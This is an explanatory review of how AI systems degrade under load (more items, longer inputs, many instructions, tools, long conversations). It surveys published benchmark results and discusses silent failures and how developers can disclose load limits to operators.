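# Load-dependent failure in AI systems and how to disclose it to operators

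## What load is and how it can make an AI system fail

Load-dependent failure is a drop in an AI system's performance caused by the amount of work it has to do at once. Each piece of work may be easy, but the system does worse because there are many pieces, the input is long or crowded, or other people's requests are competing for the same server. This matters most to whoever has to step in when the system fails, since they need to know beforehand how much load will make it fail.

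If someone pastes ten film reviews into a chatbot and asks how many are positive, the count will usually be right. With several hundred reviews, it will often be wrong, but the reply will look the same, with a number and a short explanation. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, ran this test and seven similar ones on sixteen language models, with 2 to 2,000 items at a time. They used only items that every model in a comparison set had handled correctly one at a time. The success rate fell slightly between about 20 and 100 items, noticeably above 200, and to below 20% at 2,000. The replies rarely included a warning. In a version of the test that asked for a verdict on every item, 171 of 4,620 replies covered only some of the items, and only 27 of those suggested working in batches. All sixteen models date from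 March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well handle more items before failing.

The operator, who supervises a deployed AI system and can take over from it, has the most at stake. An operator could be a clerk who signs off what a model has sorted, or an engineer watching a group of coding agents. If the system has handled ten items correctly every day, the operator has no particular reason to distrust it on a day when two hundred arrive.

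### Load and its axes

Load is the amount of work a system has to do at once, counted in a stated unit such as tokens, instructions, tasks, tracked objects or concurrent requests. A load axis is one kind of load that an experimenter can vary while holding the others fixed. Input length is one axis, and input density is another, since two radar pictures of the same size may show five aircraft or fifty. Load can also grow with the number of instructions in force at once, the number of tasks that share a session, and concurrency, which is the number of requests one server is processing at once.

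A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, usually a word or a piece of one. Reasoning tokens are those a model generates to work through a problem before it gives its final answer. The context window is the most tokens a model can accept at once, and it must also hold the model's response, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. A million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *parametric memory and context*.

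The context window is the limit on how much text a model accepts. A model can stop working properly before it reaches that limit, and most of the failures in the counting test happened well inside it.

The number of items and the length of the input are hard to separate, because a hundred reviews are also a longer text than ten. Chen and colleagues tried to separate them by padding every item with irrelevant sentences, which raised the average item from about 136 tokens to 326. This barely changed success at any given number of items. Across their ordinary runs, success also correlated more strongly with the number of items (rank correlation −0.61) than with length (−0.37). But *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five models did worse at mathematics, question answering and coding as the input grew, even when they could recite the relevant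 evidence word for word. Which matters more seems to depend on the task.

Google's engineers found that queries per second made a poor measure of a server's capacity, because one query may need far more computing than another. Google's *Handling Overload* recommends measuring capacity in resources such as processor time instead. Counting requests can also mislead for a language model's server, because a single request may contain one line of text or several books.

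### A worse answer, a late answer, no answer

Too much load can produce a worse answer, a late answer or no answer. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) distinguishes these kinds of failure as content failures, timing failures and halts.

The same load can make two models fail in different ways. *CodeWalk* (2026), a benchmark that chains programming problems together, includes a test in which the model must work out how the running time of the whole chain grows with its input. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 68.8% correct on one stage to 35.0% on ten. It always stayed within its budget, so its failures were wrong answers. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, fell from 53.8% to 3.8% when a second stage was added, and almost all of its failures were timeouts. A benchmark scores both timeouts and wrong answers as misses, although they are very different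 events for an operator.

A late answer shows on the clock, and a missing answer leaves a gap. Either way the operator can see that something is wrong and can wait, send less work or take over. A worse answer arrives on time and in the expected form. It can therefore be a silent failure: an error that comes with no sign, from the system or its interface, that anything is wrong. (Older engineering texts use the phrase for nearly the opposite. In the 2004 taxonomy a silent failure is one in which no output appears, and an error without a warning is "unsignaled".)

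An online demonstration in *Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders* (Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between a visible failure and a silent one. A small model turns typed pizza orders into tickets. When a customer asks for something that is not on the menu, the model prints a question mark, and the system asks again. On another order, it prints a valid ticket that leaves out the customer's coke. How many errors stay hidden depends partly on the system's design. In the companion study, *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026), one model made silent errors on 10.3% of orders when it wrote tickets in one format and on 4.5% in another, partly because mistakes in the second format more often produced a ticket that the software could not read.

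The operator also can't rely on asking the model how sure it is. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of Apple's on-device model, found that the model's stated confidence averaged about 99% and separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. Neither the pizza study nor the audit varied load, but they explain why errors caused by load can go unnoticed for a long time.

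A system that gives no answer usually fails visibly, but the failure can go unnoticed when silence is read as an answer or other software supplies one. If a monitoring system raises an alarm only when it finds something, its silence means "all clear", even when it has stopped working. Software around a model can also hide a missing answer by issuing its own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined failed runs of agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Some servers also trade accuracy for speed on purpose. Google advises that a search service under heavy load may search only a small part of its material and return a less accurate result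 that takes less computation. Unless the interface marks such results, the shortage of capacity lowers their quality without users being told.

### Load, difficulty and unfamiliar input

A system will fail even at a load of one if the task is too hard for it or too unlike anything in its training. Presenting the item alone several times tests for this. If the system still fails, load is not the cause. If it succeeds on the item alone but fails when other items are added, load may be the cause, but adding items often changes the task as well.

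In *CodeWalk*, for instance, the size of each stage's input depends on the previous stage's output, and one mistake about an early stage spoils everything after it. Ten stages are therefore a harder problem than one, as well as more work. Instructions interfere with each other in a similar way. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment with a rule that no line of code may exceed 79 characters. Two models obeyed it 97% and 99% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% and 20% of the time alongside five other style rules. Because all six rules constrain the same text, it is unclear from these figures how much of the drop comes from a limit of the models and how much from the rules being harder to satisfy together. Kutomanov's own test avoids this problem by using rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text. These rules can't interfere with each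 other, so adding more of them increases only the load.

The film-review test comes fairly close to this standard. Its one gap is that checking single items does not cover adding up the verdicts, which is a separate task that grows with the list.

Unfamiliar input is harder to distinguish from high load. A prompt with 2,000 reviews may be unlike almost everything in a model's training data, in which case high load and unfamiliarity occur together. An operator deciding whether to trust the model's count can ignore the distinction, but it matters to a developer trying to fix the problem, because more training on long lists might fix errors caused by unfamiliarity without fixing those caused by load.

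### The independence baseline

Some loss under load occurs even when a system's accuracy on each item stays the same. If each of *n* items succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, then all *n* succeed with probability *p*ⁿ, the independence baseline. For example, a system that gets 99% of items right will get all of 10 items right about 90% of the time, but all of 100 items right only about 37% of the time.

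| Success on one item | All of 10 | All of 100 | All of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | below 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The formula can also be solved for the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate *s*, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives as ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). With *p* = 0.99, the chance of getting every item right drops below one half at 69 items. It stays at or above 95% only up to five items.

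Excess degradation is the part of a fall in success that this baseline does not explain. The distinction matters because smaller batches reduce only excess degradation. If the baseline explains the whole loss, splitting a hundred items into ten batches of ten makes each batch more likely to be flawless, but the chance that all hundred items are right is still 37%.

The evidence that the collapse in the film-review test is a case of excess comes from the item-by-item verdicts. The 20% success rate at 2,000 items does not establish this alone, because independent errors would produce about the same rate if the model misjudged roughly one item in 1,240. (This baseline slightly underestimates success, since two opposite mistakes cancel out in a count.) Errors that rare would leave one or two wrong verdicts in a list of 2,000, but Grok 4 Fast averaged 117 in the runs that went wrong.

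Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this more directly in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*. They took problems that a model had solved alone three times out of three, joined them unchanged into one prompt, and scored each problem separately. Under the baseline, the score per problem should not change with the number of problems. Claude Opus 5, a newer model than any in the film-review test, lost about 7 percentage points on graduate-level science questions when ten shared a prompt. Small losses per item multiply. If success on each item falls from 0.99 to 0.92, the chance of getting all ten right falls from 90% to 43%. The models in the study used fewer reasoning tokens on each problem as the number of problems grew, which Li and colleagues take to be the mechanism.

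Results can also exceed the baseline. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on chains of dependent software operations, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of segments when they were tested individually. If failures were independent, it would pass about 35% of twenty-segment chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the grading did not recheck every intermediate step. Part is probably real skill, since an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can do better than the independence assumption predicts. The baseline is therefore useful for interpreting test results but is a poor substitute for testing.

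### Load curves and load limits

A load curve plots the success rate against one load axis. The load limit is the highest load at which the system still meets a stated success rate, given with its uncertainty. Kutomanov measured one for GPT-4o mini, an older model, which handled about 37 or 38 replacement rules at once with 95% of replacements correct. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit fell to 18 or 19. A limit on one axis is therefore of little use without the settings of the others. The success rate also needs to specify whether it counts replacements or whole texts. If 95% of replacements are correct and errors are independent, only about one in seven texts with 38 replacements would have no errors.

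As load grows, accuracy may stay flat and then drop steeply, fall steadily, or fall fast and then level off. Tests with up to 500 instructions in a prompt have found all three patterns. The first is the most comfortable for the operator but also the most dangerous, because the system is reliable before the drop and its performance there doesn't show where the drop begins. The operator therefore has to decide when to step in by counting the load, before any errors appear. A steady decline has no such threshold. Each added item lowers accuracy by about the same amount, so where to stop depends on how serious an error would be and how much time a person has to check. When accuracy falls fast and then levels off, most of the loss happens at small loads. Cutting the work from 200 items to 150 will hardly help, so the operator has to choose between keeping the load very low and checking everything.

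The horizontal scale of a chart can suggest the wrong shape for a curve. With *p* = 0.999, the independence baseline is 99% at 10 items, 90% at 100 and 37% at 1,000. It falls fastest at the start, but on a chart that gives each tenfold step the same width, it looks like a plateau followed by a cliff.

Few operators could measure such a curve themselves, because it takes many runs at many loads on material with known answers. A developer can do that work before release and publish the result in the system card, the document where it already reports a model's tests, abilities and limits at release.

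## Experiments on input length

Input length is the easiest load axis to vary, because an experimenter only has to add text. The results go out of date quickly. In a well-known test from 2024, only half of the models handled inputs of 32,000 tokens. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on a harder search task with inputs of up to a million tokens. But most work involves more than finding a passage, and a model that finds the right one may still use it less well when the input is long.

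### Early tests, 2023 to 2025

The simplest test hides one sentence (the "needle") in a long unrelated text (the "haystack") and asks a question that only this sentence answers. Kutomanov describes three studies that went further. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) varied the position of the needed item in the input. Accuracy was highest when the item was at the very beginning or end and noticeably lower when it was in the middle, even for models built for long inputs. *RULER* (2024) added tasks with several needles, chains of references and totals over the whole text. It tested 17 models, all advertised with windows of at least 32,000 tokens. Almost all of them found a single needle without error, but only half still did satisfactorily on the full set of tasks at 32,000 tokens.

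*NoLiMa* (2025) removed the words that the question and the needle shared. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) gives the example of a question about which character has been to Helsinki, with a needle that mentions that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. A model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki, so the test combines knowledge with search. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly on short inputs and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Since it had the knowledge, the added length must account for the drop. Eleven of the 13 models fell below half their short-input accuracy. All 13 are now several generations old.

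### Longer inputs with the same task

In many tests the task gets harder as the input grows, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of length. Chroma tried to avoid this by keeping the question and the needle fixed and adding only irrelevant text. The company sells search software for AI applications, so it has something to gain if long prompts look unreliable. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, at eight input lengths and eleven needle positions. One question asked what writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. Some needles answered in nearly the same words as the question, and others more loosely.

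On short inputs, most of the stronger models could match even a loosely worded needle to its question. As the input grew, accuracy fell in every experiment, and it fell faster when the wording was loose. Chroma then added distractors, which are sentences on the same subject that don't answer the question, such as advice from a professor instead of a classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with input length. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, which an operator can see. The GPT models more often failed silently by giving a confident wrong answer.

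A model might still overlook the needle in the text Chroma added, or be distracted by that text. The experiments in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* removed these possibilities one at a time. Each prompt contained all the evidence needed for a problem, then filler, then the question. The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions, short programs, and a very simple task of adding three numbers from a list of fifty.

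The researchers first used essays as filler. In a separate check, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation from the original as a failure. With 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on these problems still fell by 24.2%. The researchers then replaced the essays with blank space, which contains almost nothing to distract a model. Accuracy still fell by at least 7% on every task for both Llama and Mistral 7B, another small model. It also fell when the researchers moved the evidence to the end, right next to the question.

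In the last version, the researchers masked the filler. A language model processes each token by giving weights to the other tokens available to it, a step called attention. Masking a token sets its weight to zero, so the model could use the same words as in the short prompt and no others. The only difference was that the evidence and the question were 30,000 positions apart.

| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
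|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Short programs | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Distraction does not seem to fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy stayed below its short-prompt level even when the model could no longer attend to the filler. Nor does failed retrieval, since models that could recite a problem perfectly still solved it less well than before. A model might retrieve the evidence when told to recite it but not when told to solve the problem. The masked version makes this unlikely, because the model could attend to nothing else.

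It is less clear how far the result applies to larger models. The researchers could mask tokens only in the two small open models. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude model with blank space alone, and these models' scores mostly fell much less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o still did every sum correctly and lost one point on multiple choice, while Gemini gained six points in mathematics. Claude lost 67.6 points on multiple choice, but its figures need some caution because two of its four rows in the results table are identical to the last digit, probably through a copying error. The paper's headline range, drops of 13.9% to 85%, leaves out the mildest of these cases.

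The same paper describes a remedy that requires no retraining. The model first recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a new, short prompt containing only that evidence. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral's accuracy in mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to four points on questions from *RULER*. The method only works when the model can find the evidence.

### How fast retrieval improved

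Once models could reliably find single needles, developers moved to a harder test called MRCR v2 (multi-round co-reference resolution). In its eight-needle version, the model receives a long conversation in which a user makes the same request eight times, for example for a poem on a certain topic. The model must then reproduce one particular reply, such as the fourth poem, so it has to tell the poems apart by their order. The score measures how closely its output matches the requested reply.

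Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% on inputs of 512K to 1M tokens (K means 1,024). Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 78.3%. In September, OpenAI reported 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | 128K–256K tokens | 256K–512K tokens | 512K–1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | – | 78.3% |
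| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | – | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0% | 96.3% |

The two companies' figures are not fully comparable. OpenAI reports its best score across effort settings, while Anthropic reports the average of five runs. Anthropic also uses the label "256K" for prompts of 128K to 256K tokens, so its score of 91.9% is for shorter inputs than OpenAI's 91.5%.

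Claude Opus 4.7 is the exception to this progress. Its scores come from two write-ups of its system card. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the score for the shorter inputs, and *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* gives both. If a company set its load limit at the length where the score drops below 75%, the limit would be above 512K tokens for Opus 4.6 and below 256K for Opus 4.7. Upgrading would cut the limit by more than half, and the company would not know this without testing again.

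The cause of the fall is uncertain. Mowshowitz believes Opus 4.6 did well because it could use a very large, fixed budget of reasoning tokens, an option that Opus 4.7 no longer has. Opus 4.7 instead adjusts how much it reasons. But Opus 4.6 scored about the same as with the fixed budget, 93.0% and 76.0%, when Anthropic ran it with adjustable reasoning at maximum effort. Adjustable reasoning alone therefore isn't enough to explain the fall, although Opus 4.7 may reason less than Opus 4.6 did.

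### Reasoning, code and long agent runs

Opus 4.7 did not get worse at every long-input task. In the GraphWalks test, the prompt lists the connections of a large network whose points have meaningless names. The model must find either every point a given number of steps from a starting point or every point that leads directly to the starting point. The score (F1) penalizes both missing and wrong points. On the step-counting task with the longest inputs, Opus 4.6 scored 41.2, and Mowshowitz gives 58.6 for Opus 4.7, although the length ranges may differ slightly. Anthropic's launch page, *Claude Opus 4.7*, also quotes a customer who praises the model's consistency on long inputs, but this is weaker evidence because companies choose such quotes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, lists GraphWalks as its only long-context test, so it does not show whether the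 MRCR score recovered.

Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, gives scores for two later Claude models, citing Anthropic's system card. Together with the figures in the Opus 4.6 card, these scores show that the models improved quickly but still do worse on longer inputs.

| Model | Counting steps, 256K tokens | Counting steps, 1M tokens | Direct predecessors, 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.9 | 25.6 | 50.2 |
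| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5 | 41.2 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 83.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 97.5 |

Mythos 5 still lost about 12 points on the step-counting task between 256K and 1M tokens. Length may not be the only reason. Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks prompt also contains a larger network, which makes the search itself harder.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on many kinds of task with inputs from 8K to 1M tokens. It reports the average height of each load curve over the whole range instead of scores at a single length. Because the tested lengths double each time, the stretch from 512K to 1M makes up about half of this average. Raising the upper limit of the range from 128K to 1M lowered the average model's overall score by 24.3%. Opus 4.6 lost the least, 8.5%, and GLM-4.7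 without reasoning lost the most, 60.5%.

The loss also depended heavily on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.3 over the full range on learning from examples in the prompt, but its retrieval score fell from 85.0 to 49.7. For many models, scores fell less on code than on retrieval or question answering. Some of the largest drops may have occurred because Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any input that exceeded a model's context window, possibly removing the answer.

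*LEAPS* (2026) reports that as inputs grew from 8K to 128K tokens, the models' recall stayed about level, while their ability to follow something that changes over the course of the text declined steadily. Their ability to learn a pattern from examples first improved, because longer inputs contain more examples, and then declined. Most of the models named in these results are open models of moderate size, such as Qwen3.5-35B, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest models.

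*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several leading models did well on easy tasks with inputs of 128K tokens or more, but that their performance fell sharply when the researchers made the tasks harder. The models tested include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. A good score on an easy task is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on harder work of the same length.

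The most worrying results for an operator concern invented answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 mostly older models on questions about documents at 32K and 128K tokens. The median loss of accuracy at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points. Much of it came from models answering questions about people or things that the documents did not mention. GLM 4.5 Air did this 3.4% of the time at 32K tokens and 12.4% at 128K. It should have said that the documents contain no answer, so the longer input made it less likely to give a warning that an operator needs.

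Agents are harder to test because an agent's input grows as it works. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a study of software agents whose performance declined faster and faster as their conversations got longer. The agents reread files they had already processed, repeated commands that had failed, and wrote summaries that took up still more space. But an agent stuck on a hard problem will also produce a long conversation, so the length may be partly a result of failure rather than its cause.

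A long run also doesn't require a long input. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on difficult web searches, it had the model summarise its earlier work every 50,000 tokens, far below its window of one million. With these summaries, raising the total allowance from one million to ten million tokens improved results on the hardest questions. Summaries can leave out details, however, such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI has therefore given GPT-6 Astra an experimental feature in Codex, its coding tool, that lets the model keep notes and search earlier parts of a run. Anyone who sets a load limit for agents has to state whether it counts the tokens in the whole run or only those in the model's input at one moment.

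Longer inputs thus still hurt the performance of the best models of early 2026 on many tasks, and Mythos 5's GraphWalks scores suggest that they hurt newer models too, though less. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists only one long-context benchmark, MRCR. The model's score of 96.3% shows that it can find and reproduce the right passage in almost a million tokens, but MRCR doesn't measure how well it can reason about a hundred passages spread over the same length.

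### Possible mechanisms

One explanation is that attention gets spread over too many tokens. A model's attention weights always add up to one. The model gives each token a score *s*, and the token's weight is e^*s* divided by the sum of these values over all tokens. If one relevant token scores 8 and every irrelevant one scores 0, the relevant token gets about 75% of the weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, 9% among 30,000, and 0.3% among a million. The model can make up for this by scoring relevant tokens higher, but to keep half of the weight on this one, it would have to raise the token's score from about 7 to about 14 as the input grows from 1,000 tokens to a million.

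Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Kutomanov cites a study by Gong and Zhang of small models that had to compare each element of a stream with the one *n* steps earlier. Attention became more spread out as *n* increased, which Gong and Zhang linked to the models' limit. However, the study varied how far back the models had to look, not the length of a document. The masking experiment is evidence against spread attention as a full explanation, because accuracy still fell even though masked tokens receive no attention weight.

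Another explanation is that models make poor use of information at certain positions in the input. Models from 2023 were weak in the middle of the input, and *General Decision Models* (2026) reports the same weakness for two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on inputs of only 4K to 16K tokens. Chroma found no notable effect of position in its test, so the weakness seems to depend on the task or the model. Position cannot explain the whole effect of length, because Llama and Mistral still lost up to 20% and 17% when the evidence came right before the question, which should be one of the best places for it.

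Training on shorter texts could explain why distance alone hurts performance. A model that has rarely seen related passages 30,000 tokens apart during training may not have learned to connect them well. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* favours this kind of explanation, and the masking experiment fits it, since only distance changed. But a prompt with a huge masked gap is unlike anything in ordinary training, and that unfamiliarity may cause part of the loss. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on texts of different lengths. The rise in MRCR scores suggests that better training can help, but developers also changed many other things between those models.

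Models may also reason less when the input is long. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that adding a few hundred tokens of unrelated text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer additions halved it. In a further test with 30 olympiad-style mathematics problems, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones, where one would expect shorter reasoning to matter. Li and colleagues saw a similar reduction in reasoning when they put several problems into one prompt. Neither result proves that the shorter reasoning causes the errors. To show that, researchers would have to make the model reason as long as it does on a short prompt and see whether its accuracy recovers.

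More reasoning can also cause failures. In *LEAPS*, the reasoning versions of two models did much worse than their base versions, often because they used most of their output allowance on reasoning. An operator who raises the effort setting for long inputs should therefore check that the model has enough tokens left to finish its answer.

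## Experiments with many instructions in one prompt

A prompt can overload a model without being long. A company's chatbot may have to follow a hundred rules about tone, refunds and legal wording that fill only a few pages. Some models from 2026 can follow several thousand instructions at once if each asks only for a certain word. Other models from the same year almost always break at least one rule when given 80 of different kinds. How many instructions a model can handle depends on what they ask for and on whether a single miss counts as failure.

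### Up to 500 required words

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models a test they named IFScale. Each model had to write a business report that contained certain words. Each instruction named one word, and the number of words rose from 10 to 500 in steps of ten. A program then searched the reports for exact matches. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at 500 words, including 68.9% of them.

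| Model | 10 words | 50 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3, high effort | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100.0% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

The load curves had the three shapes described earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed almost flawless up to 150 required words or more, and then their accuracy dropped. GPT-4.1 declined at a roughly steady rate. Llama 4 Scout lost most of its accuracy early and then levelled off. o3 slowed down well before it made many errors. It took 26 seconds to write a report with 10 required words and 220 seconds with 250, when there was still little sign of the later drop in its accuracy.

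In May 2026 Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, repeated the test and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The three original models that were still available produced curves that closely matched the earlier ones. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize had to build a 10,000-word vocabulary to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave words out at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000. At loads of up to 5,000, GPT-5.5 included 99%, apart from one dip at 4,000, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well. These limits are rough, because Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek across all loads. GPT-6 Astra came out after the test.

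The newer models also failed in new ways. A safety filter blocked many of Opus 4.7's prompts, apparently because it classified some combinations of harmless words as dangerous. Gemini sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a polite message that it could not finish. A half-finished report is the easiest of these failures to miss, and Arize points out that someone has to read the whole output to find out whether the model stopped early.

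### Accumulated error and loss per instruction

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, measured how often a model followed each instruction and how often it followed all of them in one answer, whereas IFScale scores only single words. They took 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well, and added one to ten instructions that a program could check and that did not contradict each other, such as a minimum length, a number of bullet points or a ban on commas. GPT-4o followed a single instruction 94% of the time. Given ten, it followed each one 85% of the time but all ten 21% of the time.

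Accumulated error accounts for 40 of the 73 percentage points lost. If GPT-4o had followed each of the ten instructions as reliably as a single one, it would have followed all ten 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰), which is the independence baseline. The other 33 points are excess degradation, which arises because success on each instruction fell from 94% to 85%. At 85%, the same calculation gives 20% (0.85¹⁰), almost exactly the measured result.

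| Model | One instruction alone | Each of ten | All ten, baseline | All ten, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 or more | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B followed single instructions about equally well, so a test with one instruction per prompt would not have shown how much their performance differs with ten.

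This split is only approximate, because some instructions are harder than others. GPT-4o always included a title when asked, but got the number of sentences right only 73% of the time. Multiplying unequal success rates gives a lower result than using their average, so the true baseline may be below 54%. Unequal difficulty doesn't explain the loss, however. Harada and colleagues allowed for it by multiplying the success rates of the particular instructions in each prompt. Across six models, their predictions for ten instructions were still off by 34 points on average when they used rates measured on single instructions, but by only 2 points when they used rates measured with the other nine instructions present.

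On some tasks, some models follow each instruction as reliably when it is one of several as when it is given alone. In a second test by Harada and colleagues, with six rules about coding style, GPT-4o followed each rule 93% of the time when it was given alone and 94% of the time when all six were given together. It obeyed all six in 68% of its programs, which is about what accumulated error alone would predict.

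In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested five models on writing a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule 93.8% of the time with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20 and 23.8% with 40. With 80 rules, it broke at least one in all 160 attempts. If its failures had been independent and the added rules no harder than the first ten, it would have followed all 80 about 60% of the time. None of the other four models succeeded more than 2% of the time with 80 rules, and no model ever followed every rule when given 120 or more.

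The models could have followed most of the rules and still produced these results, because even rare errors add up over 80 rules. The results are also consistent with Arize's much higher limits, since a report that includes 99% of 5,000 words still lacks about 50 of them.

Eliav also tried four ways of formatting the rules and put them in either the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, or the user's message. None of these choices prevented the collapse. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised the share that Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 percentage points but lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7.

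### Second tasks, tools and long conversations

Models can also break a single rule when the prompt includes other tasks. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a writing task with one format rule and then added trivia, arithmetic or a news summary. Compliance fell in every combination, by between 1 and 20 percentage points. Each model's compliance dropped most with five arithmetic problems; o4-mini's fell from 86.1% to 66.7%.

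The rules may also make the added task harder. Mittal reports that o4-mini's accuracy in arithmetic fell from 93% on one problem with no format rule to 27% on three problems with a rule. On one problem with a rule, it still scored 86%. It scored 54% on five problems, higher than on three, which is hard to explain by load. The grading may account for part of the drop, because the program takes the last number in a reply as the answer, and a format rule can change how a reply ends.

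*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) gives stronger evidence that added instructions can interfere with the main task. On mathematics problems with added keyword requirements, eight models met over 94% of the requirements on average but completed the main task only 84% of the time. Longer instructions alone had almost no effect. In Harada and colleagues' coding test, however, programs passed their functional tests about as often with six style rules as with one.

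Agents face a related load from their tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a calendar search, because each tool adds a description to the prompt. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a study by Kate and colleagues in which performance fell by 7% to 85% as the number of available tools grew, and by 7% to 91% as the tools' responses got longer. Because these ranges are so wide, a limit on the number of tools is of little use unless the model and task are specified. Each new tool also gives the model another wrong option to choose, so adding tools makes the task harder as well as the prompt longer.

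In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested whether 11 models kept following rules over 50 turns of conversation, using rules from real chats such as a ban on pronouns. Between the first turn and the last, average accuracy fell by 26% with one rule, by 38% with three rules given at the start, and by 63% when the user added the three rules one at a time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11, lost up to 12%, 25% and 40% in the same three conditions.

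The 63% figure partly reflects that those conversations began with one rule and ended with three. But once the third rule had arrived, accuracy was also lower than in conversations that had all three from the beginning. The test also dropped the oldest turns when a conversation outgrew a model's context window, which could remove the rule. Lost rules can't be the whole cause, because accuracy also fell by 27% in a version where every rule in force was at most 15 turns old.

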